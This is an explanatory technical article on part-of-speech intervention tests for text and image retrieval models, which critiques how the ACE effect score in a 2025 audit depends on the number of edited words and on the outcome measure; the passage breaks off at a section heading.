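# Intervention tests for finding which parts of speech a text-retrieval or similarity model relies on

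## What the tests do and the models they are applied to

Part-of-speech intervention tests are a way to find out which kinds of word a search or similarity model depends on. Such a model ranks a set of candidates (other texts, images or videos) by how closely each one matches a query text. The scores it outputs don't show which words of the query produced them, so the tester edits the words in the query that belong to one part of speech, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives or prepositions. The tester then runs the unchanged model again on the same candidates and measures how much the ranking changes.

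A model might have to find the photograph described by the caption "the man with pierced ears is wearing glasses and an orange hat". Deleting the nouns leaves "the with pierced is wearing and an orange". Replacing the verb might give "the man with pierced ears is throwing glasses and an orange hat". Swapping the nouns around gives "the hat with pierced glasses is wearing ears and an orange man". The original and swapped captions are test items from *Conceptual Contrastive Edits in Textual and Vision-Language Retrieval* (Lymperaiou and Stamou, 2025), which audits 22 text models and one image-and-text model.

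Each edit tests something different. If the photograph stays at the top of the list after the deletion, the remaining words were enough to find it. Replacing the verb adds false information rather than just removing information, so it tests whether the model uses the action when the man, the hat and the glasses still match. The swap keeps every word and changes only the positions of the nouns. A model that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words will score the swapped caption much like the original, even though its meaning has changed.

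### From words to a ranked list

The models in the audit are bi-encoders, which turn the query and each candidate into separate vectors (lists of numbers) and then compare the vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) introduced the design behind the text models.

The model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer network then computes a vector for each token. These vectors are contextual: the one for "orange" depends on the words around it and comes out differently beside "hat" than beside "juice". A pooling step reduces the token vectors to a single vector for the sentence. Reimers and Gurevych tried three kinds of pooling (taking the vector of a special first token, taking the largest value in each position, and taking the plain average) and made the average, or mean pooling, their default. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with vectors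 $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the sentence vector is

$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The model computes a vector $v$ for each candidate in the same way, without looking at the query. Cosine similarity then compares the two:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Sorting the candidates from highest value to lowest gives the ranking.

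Averaging alone does not make a good sentence vector. When Reimers and Gurevych averaged the outputs of the transformer BERT without further training, the resulting similarities had an average correlation with human ratings of 54.81, where 100 is perfect. Averaging older, context-free word vectors did better, at 61.32. Training on labelled sentence pairs raised the base-size BERT model to 74.89. What the encoder does with nouns or verbs therefore depends a good deal on its training pairs, which is one reason to expect different encoders to react differently to the same edit.

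When a model uses mean pooling, deleting "hat" removes one vector from the average. It also changes the remaining vectors, since those for "orange" and "wearing" depended on "hat". The test measures the two effects together.

CLIP, the image-and-text model in the audit, extends the bi-encoder to images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones, so that captions and images come to share one vector space. CLIP's text encoder takes the vector at the end-of-text marker and projects it into the shared space, instead of averaging the token vectors. An explanation of a test result that relies on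 mean pooling may therefore hold for the text models but not for CLIP.

A cross-encoder instead reads the query and one candidate together and outputs a single relevance score, with no separate vector for either. This lets it compare the two texts word by word, which usually makes it more accurate than a bi-encoder. On a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, Reimers and Gurevych measured a correlation of 88.33 for a BERT cross-encoder and 85.35 for the matching bi-encoder. The gap was wider on pairs of arguments about a topic absent from training, at 57.23 against 50.65. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey, also found bi-encoders consistently less accurate, though in some cases only modestly.

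But cross-encoders are much slower than bi-encoders. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder needs about 50 million passes through the network, or about 65 hours on 2019 hardware, while a bi-encoder needs 10,000 passes and about five seconds. Sentence Transformers' *Cross-Encoders*, a documentation page for the software library behind many of these models, describes the usual compromise, in which a bi-encoder fetches the best 100 or so candidates and a cross-encoder re-ranks them. Lymperaiou and Stamou tested no cross-encoders, so their findings concern the first stage.

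### What R@k records, with a worked ranking

To summarise thousands of rankings in one number, the image-retrieval literature uses recall at $k$, written R@k. *HADA* (2023), a paper on image-text retrieval, gives the common definition: the share of queries for which a correct candidate appears among the top $k$,

$$R@k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(q,k)$$

where $N$ is the number of queries and $\mathbf{1}(q,k)$ is 1 if query $q$ has a correct candidate in its top $k$ and 0 otherwise. R@1 is the strictest case, since only first place counts.

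Recall at $k$ has a second meaning in document search. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), it is the share of all relevant items that appear in the top $k$, and the yes-or-no version is called hit at $k$. The two measures can differ when a query has several right answers. If four captions are correct, the top result can be only one of them, so recall at 1 cannot exceed 0.25 under the document-search definition but can reach 1 under the image-retrieval definition. *Object-Aware Query Perturbation for Cross-Modal Image-Text Retrieval* (Sogi, Shibata and Terao, 2024) follows the image-retrieval convention and counts an image query as a success if at least one of the image's five captions is in the top $k$.

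The next example compares the caption about the man in the orange hat with three candidate texts. Candidate A is another description of the same photograph ("a man with earrings and an orange cap looks at the camera"). Candidate B is "a woman in an orange hat sells sunglasses", and candidate C is "two dogs run across a lawn". The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Query | A (correct) | B | C | Rank of A |
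|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Nouns deleted | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Verb replaced | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Nouns swapped | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 1 |

Before any edit, A ranks first and the query contributes 1 to R@1. Deleting the nouns moves A below B, and the contribution drops to 0. Replacing the verb and swapping the nouns both leave it at 1, although replacing the verb lowers A's similarity by 0.16 and swapping the nouns lowers it by only 0.03. R@1 depends on the order of A and its closest rival, and replacing the verb lowers both of their similarities by about the same amount.

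The reverse can also happen. If B had started just ahead of A, an edit that weakened the query's match with B more than its match with A would have moved A, the correct answer, to first place, even though the edited query fits A less well than before. When results are averaged over many queries, such gains offset some of the losses.

### Why edit the query at all

An auditor could compare existing queries instead of editing them, but this would not isolate the effect of nouns. Suppose a model retrieves the right photograph more often for captions with five nouns than for captions with two. Captions with more nouns are also longer, and they tend to describe busier scenes with fewer lookalikes among the candidates. Either fact could produce the difference even if the model gives nouns no special weight.

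An intervention deliberately changes chosen words in the input while keeping the photograph, the candidates and the model the same. If the model is deterministic, any change in its ranking is therefore an effect of the edit. It may not be an effect of the part of speech, because deleting three nouns, for example, also shortens the sentence and disrupts its grammar.

The distinction between causation and correlation came into the study of neural networks from statistics. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) applies it to image classifiers, separating concepts whose presence changes a prediction, all else being equal, from concepts that merely correlate with it. In one of its examples, the ideal way to test whether maleness affects a classifier that recognises doctors would be to replace every male doctor in a picture with a female doctor in the same clothes and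 position. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts this approach with TCAV, an earlier score that measures only how strongly a concept is associated with a prediction.

Such interventions are difficult on images, so the 2019 paper approximates them with image-generating models. They are much easier on text, because a short program can find and remove the nouns in a caption.

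### The 2022 study of colours, sizes and antonyms

The tests on parts of speech grew out of a narrower experiment. Lymperaiou, Manoliadis and colleagues (2022), in *Towards explainable evaluation of language models*, a paper for the computational-linguistics conference COLING, tested how well sentence encoders match descriptions of the same picture. A caption served as the query, and each image was represented only by the average vector of its written descriptions. On the largest collection, which held about 34,000 images, the best encoder they tested was a small model called paraphrase-MiniLM-L3, which ranked the correct image first for 15.31% of queries.

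The researchers then changed one kind of attribute at a time. They replaced colours with distant colours, size words with their opposites (such as "large" with "tiny"), and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. They could change only captions that contained a suitable word, which were 47.04% of captions for colours and about 31% each for sizes and antonyms.

The correct image changed position in the ranking for around 70% of the edited queries. When the replacement colour came from the dataset's own vocabulary, 49.73% of correct images fell, 22.35% rose and 27.92% stayed in place. R@1 changed little, from 15.31% to 14.52% after the colour edits, 15.13% after the antonyms and 15.19% after the size changes. Lymperaiou and colleagues concluded that the system responds in virtually the same way to faithful and distorted queries. After reading individual failures, they added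 that the encoder tends to retain the type of object but not the altered attribute.

The individual failures are good evidence for that second observation. The near-constant R@1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to be an average over all 34,000 queries, more than half of which contained no colour to edit. A fall of 0.79 points over the whole set is a net loss of about 270 first places. If all of that loss came from the 16,007 queries with a changed colour, their R@1 fell by roughly 1.7 points, or about a ninth of their first places if they began at the average rate. That effect is modest, but about twice the overall drop. Nearly 85% of queries had also failed before editing, and R@1 does not register a correct image slipping from 40th place to 90th.

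The 70% figure has the opposite weakness, because almost any rewording will shift a rank by a place or two among 34,000 candidates. The study reports the direction of the moves but not their size, and it does not compare them with the effect of a harmless edit.

The failure labels are also somewhat noisy. In a crowdsourced check of the study's failed retrievals, evaluators judged 23.30% to be acceptable because the top-ranked image fitted the query, even though the caption came from a different image.

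### The 2025 audit of four parts of speech

Lymperaiou and Stamou kept the basic procedure but extended it from a few kinds of adjective to adjectives in general, nouns, verbs and adpositions (the class that includes English prepositions). They used the Flickr caption collection, which Young, Lai and colleagues describe in *From image descriptions to visual denotations* as 158,915 crowdsourced captions for 31,783 photographs of everyday activities. Each photograph has five captions by different people, and Lymperaiou and Stamou always edited the first.

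In the text-only test, the candidates are the other four captions of each photograph, unedited. In the CLIP test, the candidates are the photographs. The auditors also run CLIP in the other direction, with a photograph as the query and captions as the candidates. The edits must then be applied to the whole candidate pool instead of the query, so the two directions are less comparable than their shared labels imply.

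The tests treat all 23 models as black boxes, using only the text or images that go in and the ranking that comes out. They compare R@1 before and after each edit. An average caption has 3.2 nouns, 1.4 adpositions, 1.2 verbs and just under one adjective, so editing every noun changes far more text than editing every verb. The Average Contrastive Effect (ACE) corrects for this by dividing the relative change in R@1 by the number of words edited.

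The audit keeps the same correct answer after every edit. If an edit changes a black dog to a brown one in the caption, the photograph of the black dog still counts as correct, so a model that understands colour perfectly should lose R@1. A large effect is a sign of sensitivity, which is mostly desirable in this design. *CompoSET* (2026), a newer benchmark for image-and-text bi-encoders, removes the ambiguity by adding a second picture that fits the edited caption, so a model has to match each caption to its own picture.

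The 22 text encoders differ mainly in their training data. According to the 2022 study, one family was trained on about a billion sentence pairs of many kinds, another on 215 million questions and answers, and one model on 100,000 Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages. The paraphrase family, the largest in the audit, was trained partly on image captions, including Flickr's, so matching two captions of the same photograph is close to its training task. The encoders' accuracy on unedited queries also varies widely. On the 30,000-image Flickr set in 2022, the best encoder had an R@1 of 42.0%, while the model trained on Google searches had 21.3%.

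Lymperaiou and Stamou do not say which version of CLIP (Radford and colleagues trained eight) or which portion of the Flickr data they used in their audit.

The models were also not new in 2025. Of the 22 encoders, 21 already appear in the 2022 study's tables, and CLIP dates from 2021. The current *Quickstart* for the Sentence Transformers library demonstrates bi-encoders with Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma 2, neither of which is in the audit.

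## How a change in ranking becomes an effect score

Each edit in an intervention test yields two recall figures, one for the original queries and one for the edited ones. To turn them into a single effect score, the tester must decide whether to keep the sign of the change, whether to express it relative to the original recall, and whether to adjust for how much text was edited. The score in the 2025 audit, the Average Contrastive Effect (ACE), resembles the average causal effect, a standard quantity in statistics, but differs from it on all three decisions. These differences can change which part of speech looks most important.

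### The average causal effect

Let $X$ be a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), and let $Y$ be an outcome. The expression $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=1]$ is the average outcome among cases where the feature happened to be present. The expression $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=1)]$ is the average outcome when an experimenter makes the feature present in every case and leaves everything else alone. The average causal effect is the difference between two averages of this second kind:

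$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=0)]$$

For a retrieval test, $X$ could be the presence of nouns in the captions, and $Y$ could be 1 when the correct candidate ranks first and 0 when it doesn't. The two averages are R@1 with the nouns and R@1 with the nouns deleted. If they are 0.60 and 0.10, the nouns have an average causal effect of 0.50, which means the correct candidate ranks first in 50 more queries per 100 when the nouns are present.

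This quantity is much easier to measure on a model than on people. A patient in a drug trial either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers never observe both outcomes for the same person and have to compare groups. A deterministic model can process the same caption with and without its nouns, so the tester can measure the effect on each query (the individual causal effect) and average over queries. The average could still differ for another set of queries.

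### Versions for neural networks

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, adapted the average causal effect to the individual input values of a network, such as the brightness of one pixel. A continuous input has no natural "absent" setting to subtract, so they subtracted a baseline. The effect on output $y$ of setting input $x_i$ to the value $\alpha$ is

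$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)] - \text{baseline}_{x_i}$$

where the baseline is the average output over all the values that $x_i$ could take. Without other information, they treat every value in the input's range as equally likely.

They average over the other inputs as well, because the effect of one input can depend on the rest. One of their examples is the function $y = ab$. Raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when $b$ is 5, and adds 100 when $b$ is 100. If both inputs range evenly and independently from 0 to 10, the average of $b$ is 5, so setting $a$ to 3 gives an average output of 15. The baseline is 25, so the effect is −10. Setting $a$ to 8 gives an effect of +15.

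Words in a caption interact in a similar way. Deleting "orange" from the caption about the man in the orange hat should worsen the ranking only slightly if no other candidate shows a man in a hat, but much more if several do. Choosing a baseline is also a problem because no noun is neutral. Deleting a noun compares it with nothing, while replacing it compares it with a wrong noun, and there's no reason to expect the two effects to be the same size.

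*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* applies the same idea to concepts in images instead of single inputs. For a classifier $f$, an image $I$ and a concept $C_0$, the causal concept effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C_0=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C_0=0)]$$

This is the average causal effect of the concept on the classifier's output, as the paper acknowledges. The definition assumes that the tester can change one concept while leaving every other concept the same, which may be impossible when two concepts exclude each other. The assumption is also doubtful for text edits, since deleting every noun from a caption leaves its adjectives with nothing to describe.

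The paper tests the measure on pictures of a single red or green bar, which a network has to classify as horizontal or vertical. For each test picture, the researchers flipped the colour and recorded the signed change in the network's output, then averaged the changes. The effect of colour was zero, even for a network trained on data in which 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. TCAV, the association-based score, gave colour a value of 1.0 for that network.

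In this case the network did ignore colour, because it made the same prediction for both versions of a picture. But the average change can also be zero when colour affects every prediction, for example if turning red bars green raises the output by 0.3 on half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half. Averaging the absolute values of the changes would reveal the dependence but hide its direction.

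Researchers also use the name "average causal effect" for other formulas. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) bases its version on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a nonnegative measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) splits the total effect into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through other inputs. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) uses "ACE" to abbreviate "average causal effect", but it is unrelated to the audit's score.

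### SemVarEffect and the cost of a harmless rewording

Almost any edit to a sentence changes a model's output a little, even when the meaning stays the same. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score, SemVarEffect, that subtracts this change. The score measures whether text-to-image models respond to changes of meaning caused by word order.

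Each test item has three sentences. The anchor might be "a mouse chasing a cat". Reordering it as "a cat chasing a mouse" changes the meaning, while "a cat being chased by a mouse" keeps it. The image model generates one picture for each sentence. Vision-language models then give an alignment score $S(T,I)$ between 0 and 1 for how well a sentence $T$ fits a picture $I$, with up to 0.5 for the right objects and up to 0.5 for the right relations between them.

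For the anchor $T_a$ with picture $I_a$, and a reworded sentence $T_p$ with picture $I_p$, the amount of visual change is

$$\gamma = |S(T_a,I_p) - S(T_a,I_a)| + |S(T_p,I_p) - S(T_p,I_a)|$$

Zhu and colleagues calculate $\gamma$ once for the rewording that changes the meaning and once for the rewording that keeps it. The score is the difference:

$$\kappa = \gamma_{\text{changed}} - \gamma_{\text{kept}}$$

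For example, suppose a model draws the right animal doing the chasing. Each sentence's fit is rated 0.9 for its own picture and 0.5 for the picture of the opposite scene, so $\gamma_{\text{changed}}$ is 0.8. The passive sentence produces nearly the same picture as the anchor, and each rating moves by only 0.05, so $\gamma_{\text{kept}}$ is 0.1 and $\kappa$ is 0.7. A second model draws a cat chasing a mouse for all three sentences. Small differences between its pictures move every rating by 0.05, so both values of $\gamma$ are 0.1 and $\kappa$ is 0.

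The absolute values are necessary because the two halves of $\gamma$ normally have opposite signs. When the picture changes from the anchor's to the reworded sentence's, the anchor fits worse and the reworded sentence fits better, so the two halves would cancel in a plain sum. But absolute values also turn random variation into an apparent effect, since the size of a difference is never negative. Subtracting one $\gamma$ from the other removes much of this, because the same kind of variation affects both. The final score, $\kappa$, keeps its sign, and a negative value means that the harmless rewording changed the pictures more than the meaningful one did.

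The best two of 13 image generators, CogView-3-Plus and Ideogram 2, scored about 0.2 out of 1. Scores were 0.07 for changes in the relations between objects and 0.17 to 0.19 for changes in attributes. Ordinary alignment scores were between 0.6 and 0.8, so models that looked fairly competent by that measure responded only weakly to word order.

Zhu and colleagues' meaning-preserving sentences can include passives and slight rephrasings, while their meaning-changing sentences come from swapping or rearranging words. Part of $\kappa$ could therefore reflect the kind of edit rather than the change in meaning.

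### The formula in the 2025 audit

Lymperaiou and Stamou define ACE as

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,|o-o^*|/o\,\right]}{n} \times \text{scale}$$

Here $o$ is the outcome with the original queries (R@1 in the audit's published scores) and $o^*$ is the outcome with the edited queries. The fraction $|o-o^*|/o$ is the relative change, so a fall in R@1 from 0.60 to 0.42 gives 0.30. The divisor $n$ is the total number of words edited across all queries. The scale is 100,000, used only to avoid long strings of zeros after the decimal point.

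The expectation sign is harder to interpret. R@1 for a whole test set is a single number, so there is nothing to average. If $o$ is the result for one query, it can only be 1 or 0, and the fraction is undefined whenever the unedited query failed. This would affect a large share of the data. On Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 captioned photographs, Lymperaiou and colleagues found in 2022 that sentence encoders failed to rank the right image first for 43% to 67% of unedited queries.

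Averaging only over the queries that succeed before an edit can give a different result from the relative change in R@1 over the whole test set. The average leaves out queries that succeed only after the edit. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 queries succeed at first. After an edit, 540 of them fail and 40 of the earlier failures succeed, which leaves 100 successes. R@1 falls by 500/600, or 83%, but the average drop over the initially successful queries is 540/600, or 90%. The calculations below use the test-set version, which is defined as long as the model gets at least one query right before the edit.

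That version takes the absolute value after averaging, when gains and losses on individual queries have already offset each other. The absolute value therefore can't recover the hidden dependence in the red-and-green example. It only removes the direction of the overall result. An edit that raises R@1 from 0.50 to 0.55 has the same ACE as one that lowers it from 0.50 to 0.45, if both change the same number of words.

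Relative change also gives a weaker model a higher score for the same number of lost first places. Within one of the audit's results columns, every encoder receives the same edited captions, so $n$ is the same and the scores differ only by relative change. When all nouns are deleted, the encoder trained on Google searches scores 3.51 and paraphrase-TinyBERT scores 3.34. In the 2022 study, their unedited R@1 on Flickr8k was 32.6% and 56.9%, respectively. If their unedited R@1 values were similar to these in 2025, the Google-trained encoder lost only about 60% as many first places as paraphrase-TinyBERT, despite its higher score.

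Relative change is a reasonable choice for a reader who wants to know what fraction of a model's success depends on nouns. A reader choosing a model to deploy would care more about how many queries fail. Publishing $o$ and $o^*$ next to the score would give both readers what they need.

ACE also lacks the kind of subtraction that Zhu and colleagues use. If an encoder loses a few first places whenever a caption is edited, whichever words change, ACE includes that loss in the effect of nouns or verbs.

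### How the smallest edit can score highest

A made-up test shows how dividing by $n$ can affect the score. An encoder has an R@1 of 0.60 on 1,000 captions, which contain 3,200 nouns and 1,200 verbs. The last column gives the highest score each edit could reach if R@1 fell to zero.

| Edit | Words edited | R@1 after | Relative change | ACE | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nouns deleted | 3,200 | 0.10 | 83.3% | 26.0 | 31.3 |
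| One noun per caption deleted | 1,000 | 0.42 | 30.0% | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| All verbs deleted | 1,200 | 0.48 | 20.0% | 16.7 | 83.3 |

Deleting all the nouns loses the most first places: 500, compared with 180 for deleting one noun per caption and 120 for deleting the verbs. But the one-noun edit has the highest average causal effect (ACE), because each noun it deletes removes more first places on average. A reader who takes a high ACE to mean a large loss of accuracy would therefore get the order of the two noun edits wrong.

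The last column follows from the formula. R@1 can't fall below zero, so the relative change in a falling R@1 can't exceed 1. Therefore

$$\text{ACE} \leq \frac{\text{scale}}{n}$$

An edit that raises R@1 could break this limit only by more than doubling it, which is impossible when R@1 starts above 0.5.

The maximum possible score falls as the number of edited words rises. With 3,200 deleted nouns it is 31.3, so even if the encoder failed on every query, the deletion would score only slightly above the 30.0 of the one-noun edit. More generally, suppose that captions contain $m$ nouns each and that deleting one noun per caption lowers R@1 by a fraction $r$. If $r$ is greater than $1/m$, the one-noun edit will score higher than deleting every noun, however far R@1 falls when all the nouns are gone. At 3.2 nouns per caption, this happens when deleting one noun per caption lowers R@1 by more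 than 31%.

### What the ceiling implies about the audit

The audit's results tables give scores without $n$, but the ceiling sets an upper limit on $n$. The highest score for deleting all nouns is 3.51, so the audit deleted at most about 28,490 nouns (100,000 divided by 3.51). Lymperaiou and Stamou report an average of 3.181 nouns per caption, so this limit corresponds to about 8,960 captions. Both limits are calculated from the published scores and averages, and are not counts reported by the two researchers.

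The tests must have used a smaller set than the full Flickr collection of 31,783 photographs. One caption for each photograph would contain about 101,000 nouns, and no score for deleting them could exceed 0.99, but every encoder in the audit scores at least 3.01.

Flickr8k is a plausible candidate, since the same group had used it in 2022. With 8,000 captions, the noun-deletion scores would mean that R@1 fell by 77% to 89%. A much smaller sample is less plausible, because with 1,000 captions the top score would mean that deleting every noun reduced the most affected encoder's R@1 by only 11%.

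The highest score in the audit's text-retrieval tables is some evidence against the Flickr8k guess. That score, 17.4 for replacing verbs with more specific ones, implies at most about 5,750 edited verbs. At the audit's average of 1.2249 verbs per caption, 8,000 captions would contain about 9,800 verbs. Either at least two in five verbs went unedited, perhaps because WordNet offered no more specific verb, or the set had fewer than 8,000 captions.

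If the guess is right, the range of possible scores differed greatly between parts of speech. The next table assumes 8,000 captions and an edit applied to every word of the part of speech being tested.

| Part of speech | Words per caption | Words edited | Highest possible ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 3.181 | 25,448 | 3.9 |
| Adpositions | 1.4292 | 11,434 | 8.7 |
| Verbs | 1.2249 | 9,799 | 10.2 |
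| Adjectives | 0.9817 | 7,854 | 12.7 |

Lymperaiou and Stamou highlight scores of 4 or more as high. On these figures, an encoder that lost every first place when nouns were removed would score just under 4, while one that lost about 39% of first places after a verb edit would reach 4. A fixed threshold is therefore a poor way to compare nouns with verbs.

The ceiling also offers a simpler explanation for why deleting one noun per caption scores higher than deleting all of them with some encoders. Lymperaiou and Stamou conclude that editing a single noun is proportionately more influential in those cases. The clearest example is the encoder trained on Google searches, which scores 5.86 for one noun and 3.51 for all nouns. With 8,000 captions, that means deleting one noun per caption removed 47% of first places and deleting every noun removed 89%. The remaining two or so nouns per caption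 could not each have had as large an effect as the first, because R@1 would have had to fall by 149%, and it cannot fall by more than 100%.

Saturation also reduces the differences between encoders. Deleting all nouns gives scores from 3.01 to 3.51, while deleting one noun gives scores from 1.86 to 5.86. Once an edit destroys most of every model's performance, it is hard to tell from the score which models depend more heavily on nouns.

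### When dividing by the number of words is fair

Lymperaiou and Stamou divide by $n$ for good reason. Captions contain more nouns than verbs, so, as they point out, noun edits could have a larger effect either because nouns matter more or merely because more words were changed. They divide to separate these two explanations.

This works well when $n$ differs because of how many captions contain an editable word. Suppose the edit removes exactly one word from each affected caption and makes 30% of the previously successful queries among them fail. If all 1,000 captions contain an editable word, R@1 falls by 30% and $n$ is 1,000. If only 500 do, and they start with the same success rate as the rest, R@1 falls by 15% and $n$ is 500. The ACE is 30 in both cases, which correctly shows that the edit is equally damaging where it applies. The raw fall in R@1 would obscure this.

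In the group's 2022 experiment, replacing colours lowered R@1 by 5.2% in relative terms, 4.4 times the 1.2% drop from replacing adjectives with antonyms. But the colour edits changed 16,007 captions and the antonym edits only 10,523. If each caption had one edited word, the ACE values would be 0.32 and 0.11, a ratio of 2.9. Part of the apparent importance of colour came from colour words being more common.

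The division is much less reliable when $n$ differs because of the number of words edited in each caption. It is then accurate only if every deletion lowers R@1 by the same amount, regardless of which other words have been deleted. In the example with 1,000 captions, deleting one noun from each lowered R@1 by 0.18. If all 3.2 nouns per caption had the same effect, deleting them all would lower R@1 by 0.576, to 0.024, and both edits would have an ACE of 30. R@1 actually fell to 0.10, which gives an ACE of 26.0, because the later deletions lowered it by less than the first.

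Redundant words produce the opposite error. If a caption mentions a surfer, a wave and a surfboard, a model may still retrieve the right photograph after any one of these nouns is deleted, since the other two suggest the third. If deleting one noun per caption lowered R@1 only from 0.60 to 0.57, the ACE would be 5.0, while deleting all nouns would still give 26.0. A noun has no single effect because its effect depends on which words remain, as the effect of $a$ depended on $b$ in the multiplication example.

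Editing one word per caption avoids most of this trouble. In *Knowledge-Based Counterfactual Queries for Visual Question Answering*, Stoikou, Lymperaiou and Stamou deleted one randomly chosen noun from each question about an image and compared accuracy before and after, so they needed no per-word correction. The audit includes one-word versions of many of its edits, and these compare parts of speech more fairly than the versions that edit every word. A tester could also delete one, two and three nouns in turn to check directly whether the losses add up.

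Dividing by the total number of edited words creates a separate problem, because that total grows with the test set while R@1 is already an average. If a tester doubled the number of captions and everything else stayed the same, the edits would still lower R@1 by the same fraction, but $n$ would double, so ACE would halve. The score of 30.0 for deleting one noun from each of 1,000 captions would become 15.0 for 2,000 captions.

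ACE values from different datasets are therefore not comparable. The 2022 colour edits would have an ACE of about 0.32 for the encoder paraphrase-MiniLM-L3 on about 34,000 captions. In the 2025 audit, the closely related paraphrase-MiniLM-L6 scores 3.3 for the same kind of edit. Multiplying each score by its number of captions, again assuming 8,000 for the audit, reduces this tenfold gap to a factor of about 2.4. The remaining difference could come from the different models, photographs or descriptions.

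Dividing by the average number of edited words per caption would remove this dependence on test-set size. In the made-up test, this gives 0.26 for deleting all nouns, 0.30 for deleting one noun and 0.17 for deleting the verbs, the same order as with ACE. The problems with saturation and redundant words would remain.

### What other outcome measures register

The 2022 study reported several outcomes for the same edits, so readers can see how much a result depends on using R@1. Besides R@1 and R@10, it used mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the correct image. A correct image contributes 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.1 in tenth. The table shows changes in percentage points over all queries, followed by the share of edited queries whose correct image fell or rose in the ranking.

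| Edit in the 2022 study | R@1 | R@10 | MRR | Fell | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours replaced from the dataset's vocabulary | −0.79 | −1.43 | −0.96 | 49.73% | 22.35% |
| Adjectives replaced with antonyms | −0.18 | −0.66 | −0.35 | 41.30% | 27.73% |
| Sizes reversed | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.13 | 37.26% | 28.28% |

The three edits rank in the same order on every measure, but the gaps between them vary. The antonym edits look only slightly more harmful than the size edits by R@1, but about four times as harmful by R@10. Many of the correct images that the antonyms pushed down must have ranked 2nd to 10th before the edit, where a fall doesn't change R@1.

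The last two columns show why the sign matters. The three edits move the right image about equally often, in 66% to 72% of cases. But the percentage of falls minus the percentage of rises is 27% for colours, 14% for antonyms and 9% for sizes. Replacing a colour therefore tends to push the right image down the ranking, while reversing a size has only a slight tendency to do so.

Other measures detect changes that R@1 misses, though each misses something too. The simplest is the change in cosine similarity between the query and the correct candidate. It captures the drop of 0.16 when the verb is replaced in the orange-hat example, but it doesn't show that the correct candidate's margin over the next-best one, which determines whether it ranks first, shrank only from 0.13 to 0.12.

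Cosine changes are also hard to compare across models. If one encoder gives unrelated sentences similarities close to 0 and another gives them 0.6, a fall of 0.1 is a much bigger change for the second. Ranks don't have this problem because they depend only on order.

Rank shift is the number of places the correct candidate moves. It reflects a fall from 40th place to 90th, which leaves R@1 and R@10 unchanged. However, a few large moves can dominate the average, and a shift of 50 places means less among 34,000 candidates than among 100.

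Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives most weight to the top of the list and allows candidates to be partly relevant. Each candidate contributes its relevance divided by $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, and the total is divided by the highest total that any ordering could achieve. With one correct candidate, nDCG is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.19 in 40th and 0.15 in 90th. nDCG is more useful when several candidates deserve credit. For example, an incorrect caption about a woman in an orange hat is closer to the correct one than a caption about two dogs, and nDCG can give a model credit for ranking it higher.

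Rank correlation compares the entire order before and after the edit. Kendall's version counts the pairs of candidates that keep their order, subtracts the pairs that reverse and divides by the total number of pairs. Deleting the nouns in the orange-hat example changed the order from A, B, C to B, A, C. Two pairs kept their order and one reversed, so the correlation is 1/3. This measure can be calculated without knowing which candidate is correct, and it can detect changes in the order of the wrong candidates even when the right one stays first. But it gives reversals at the bottom of the list the same weight as reversals at the top. With 34,000 candidates there are about 578 million pairs, and moving the correct candidate down 50 places reverses only 50 of them, so the correlation barely changes.

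The following table compares the measures in three situations where R@1 doesn't change.

| Measure | Correct candidate stays first but matches less well | Correct candidate falls from 40th to 90th | Correct candidate stays first while wrong ones change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cosine similarity | Falls | Usually falls | May not change |
| Rank shift | 0 | 50 places | 0 |
| nDCG with one correct candidate | No change | 0.19 to 0.15 | No change |
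| Rank correlation | 1 if the order stays the same | Slightly below 1 if nothing else moves | Below 1 |

Lymperaiou and Stamou note that ACE can work with any evaluation measure, but some measures fit the formula badly. Cosine similarity can be close to zero, and dividing by it would turn a tiny change into an enormous score. It can also be negative, which would make the score negative whichever way the similarity moved. With rank, moving from first place to second is a relative change of 100%, and moving from first to 90th is a change of 8,900%, so the ceiling of scale divided by $n$ no longer applies and a handful of queries could determine the result. For both measures, the plain signed difference is easier to interpret.

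## Deleting the words of one part of speech

Deletion is the simplest intervention because it removes words from the query without replacing them. If the correct candidate then no longer ranks first, the model may have relied on the information in the deleted words, or the broken sentence left behind may have affected the ranking. Either could lower R@1, so a drop alone doesn't show which was the cause.

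### From a tagged caption to a new ranking

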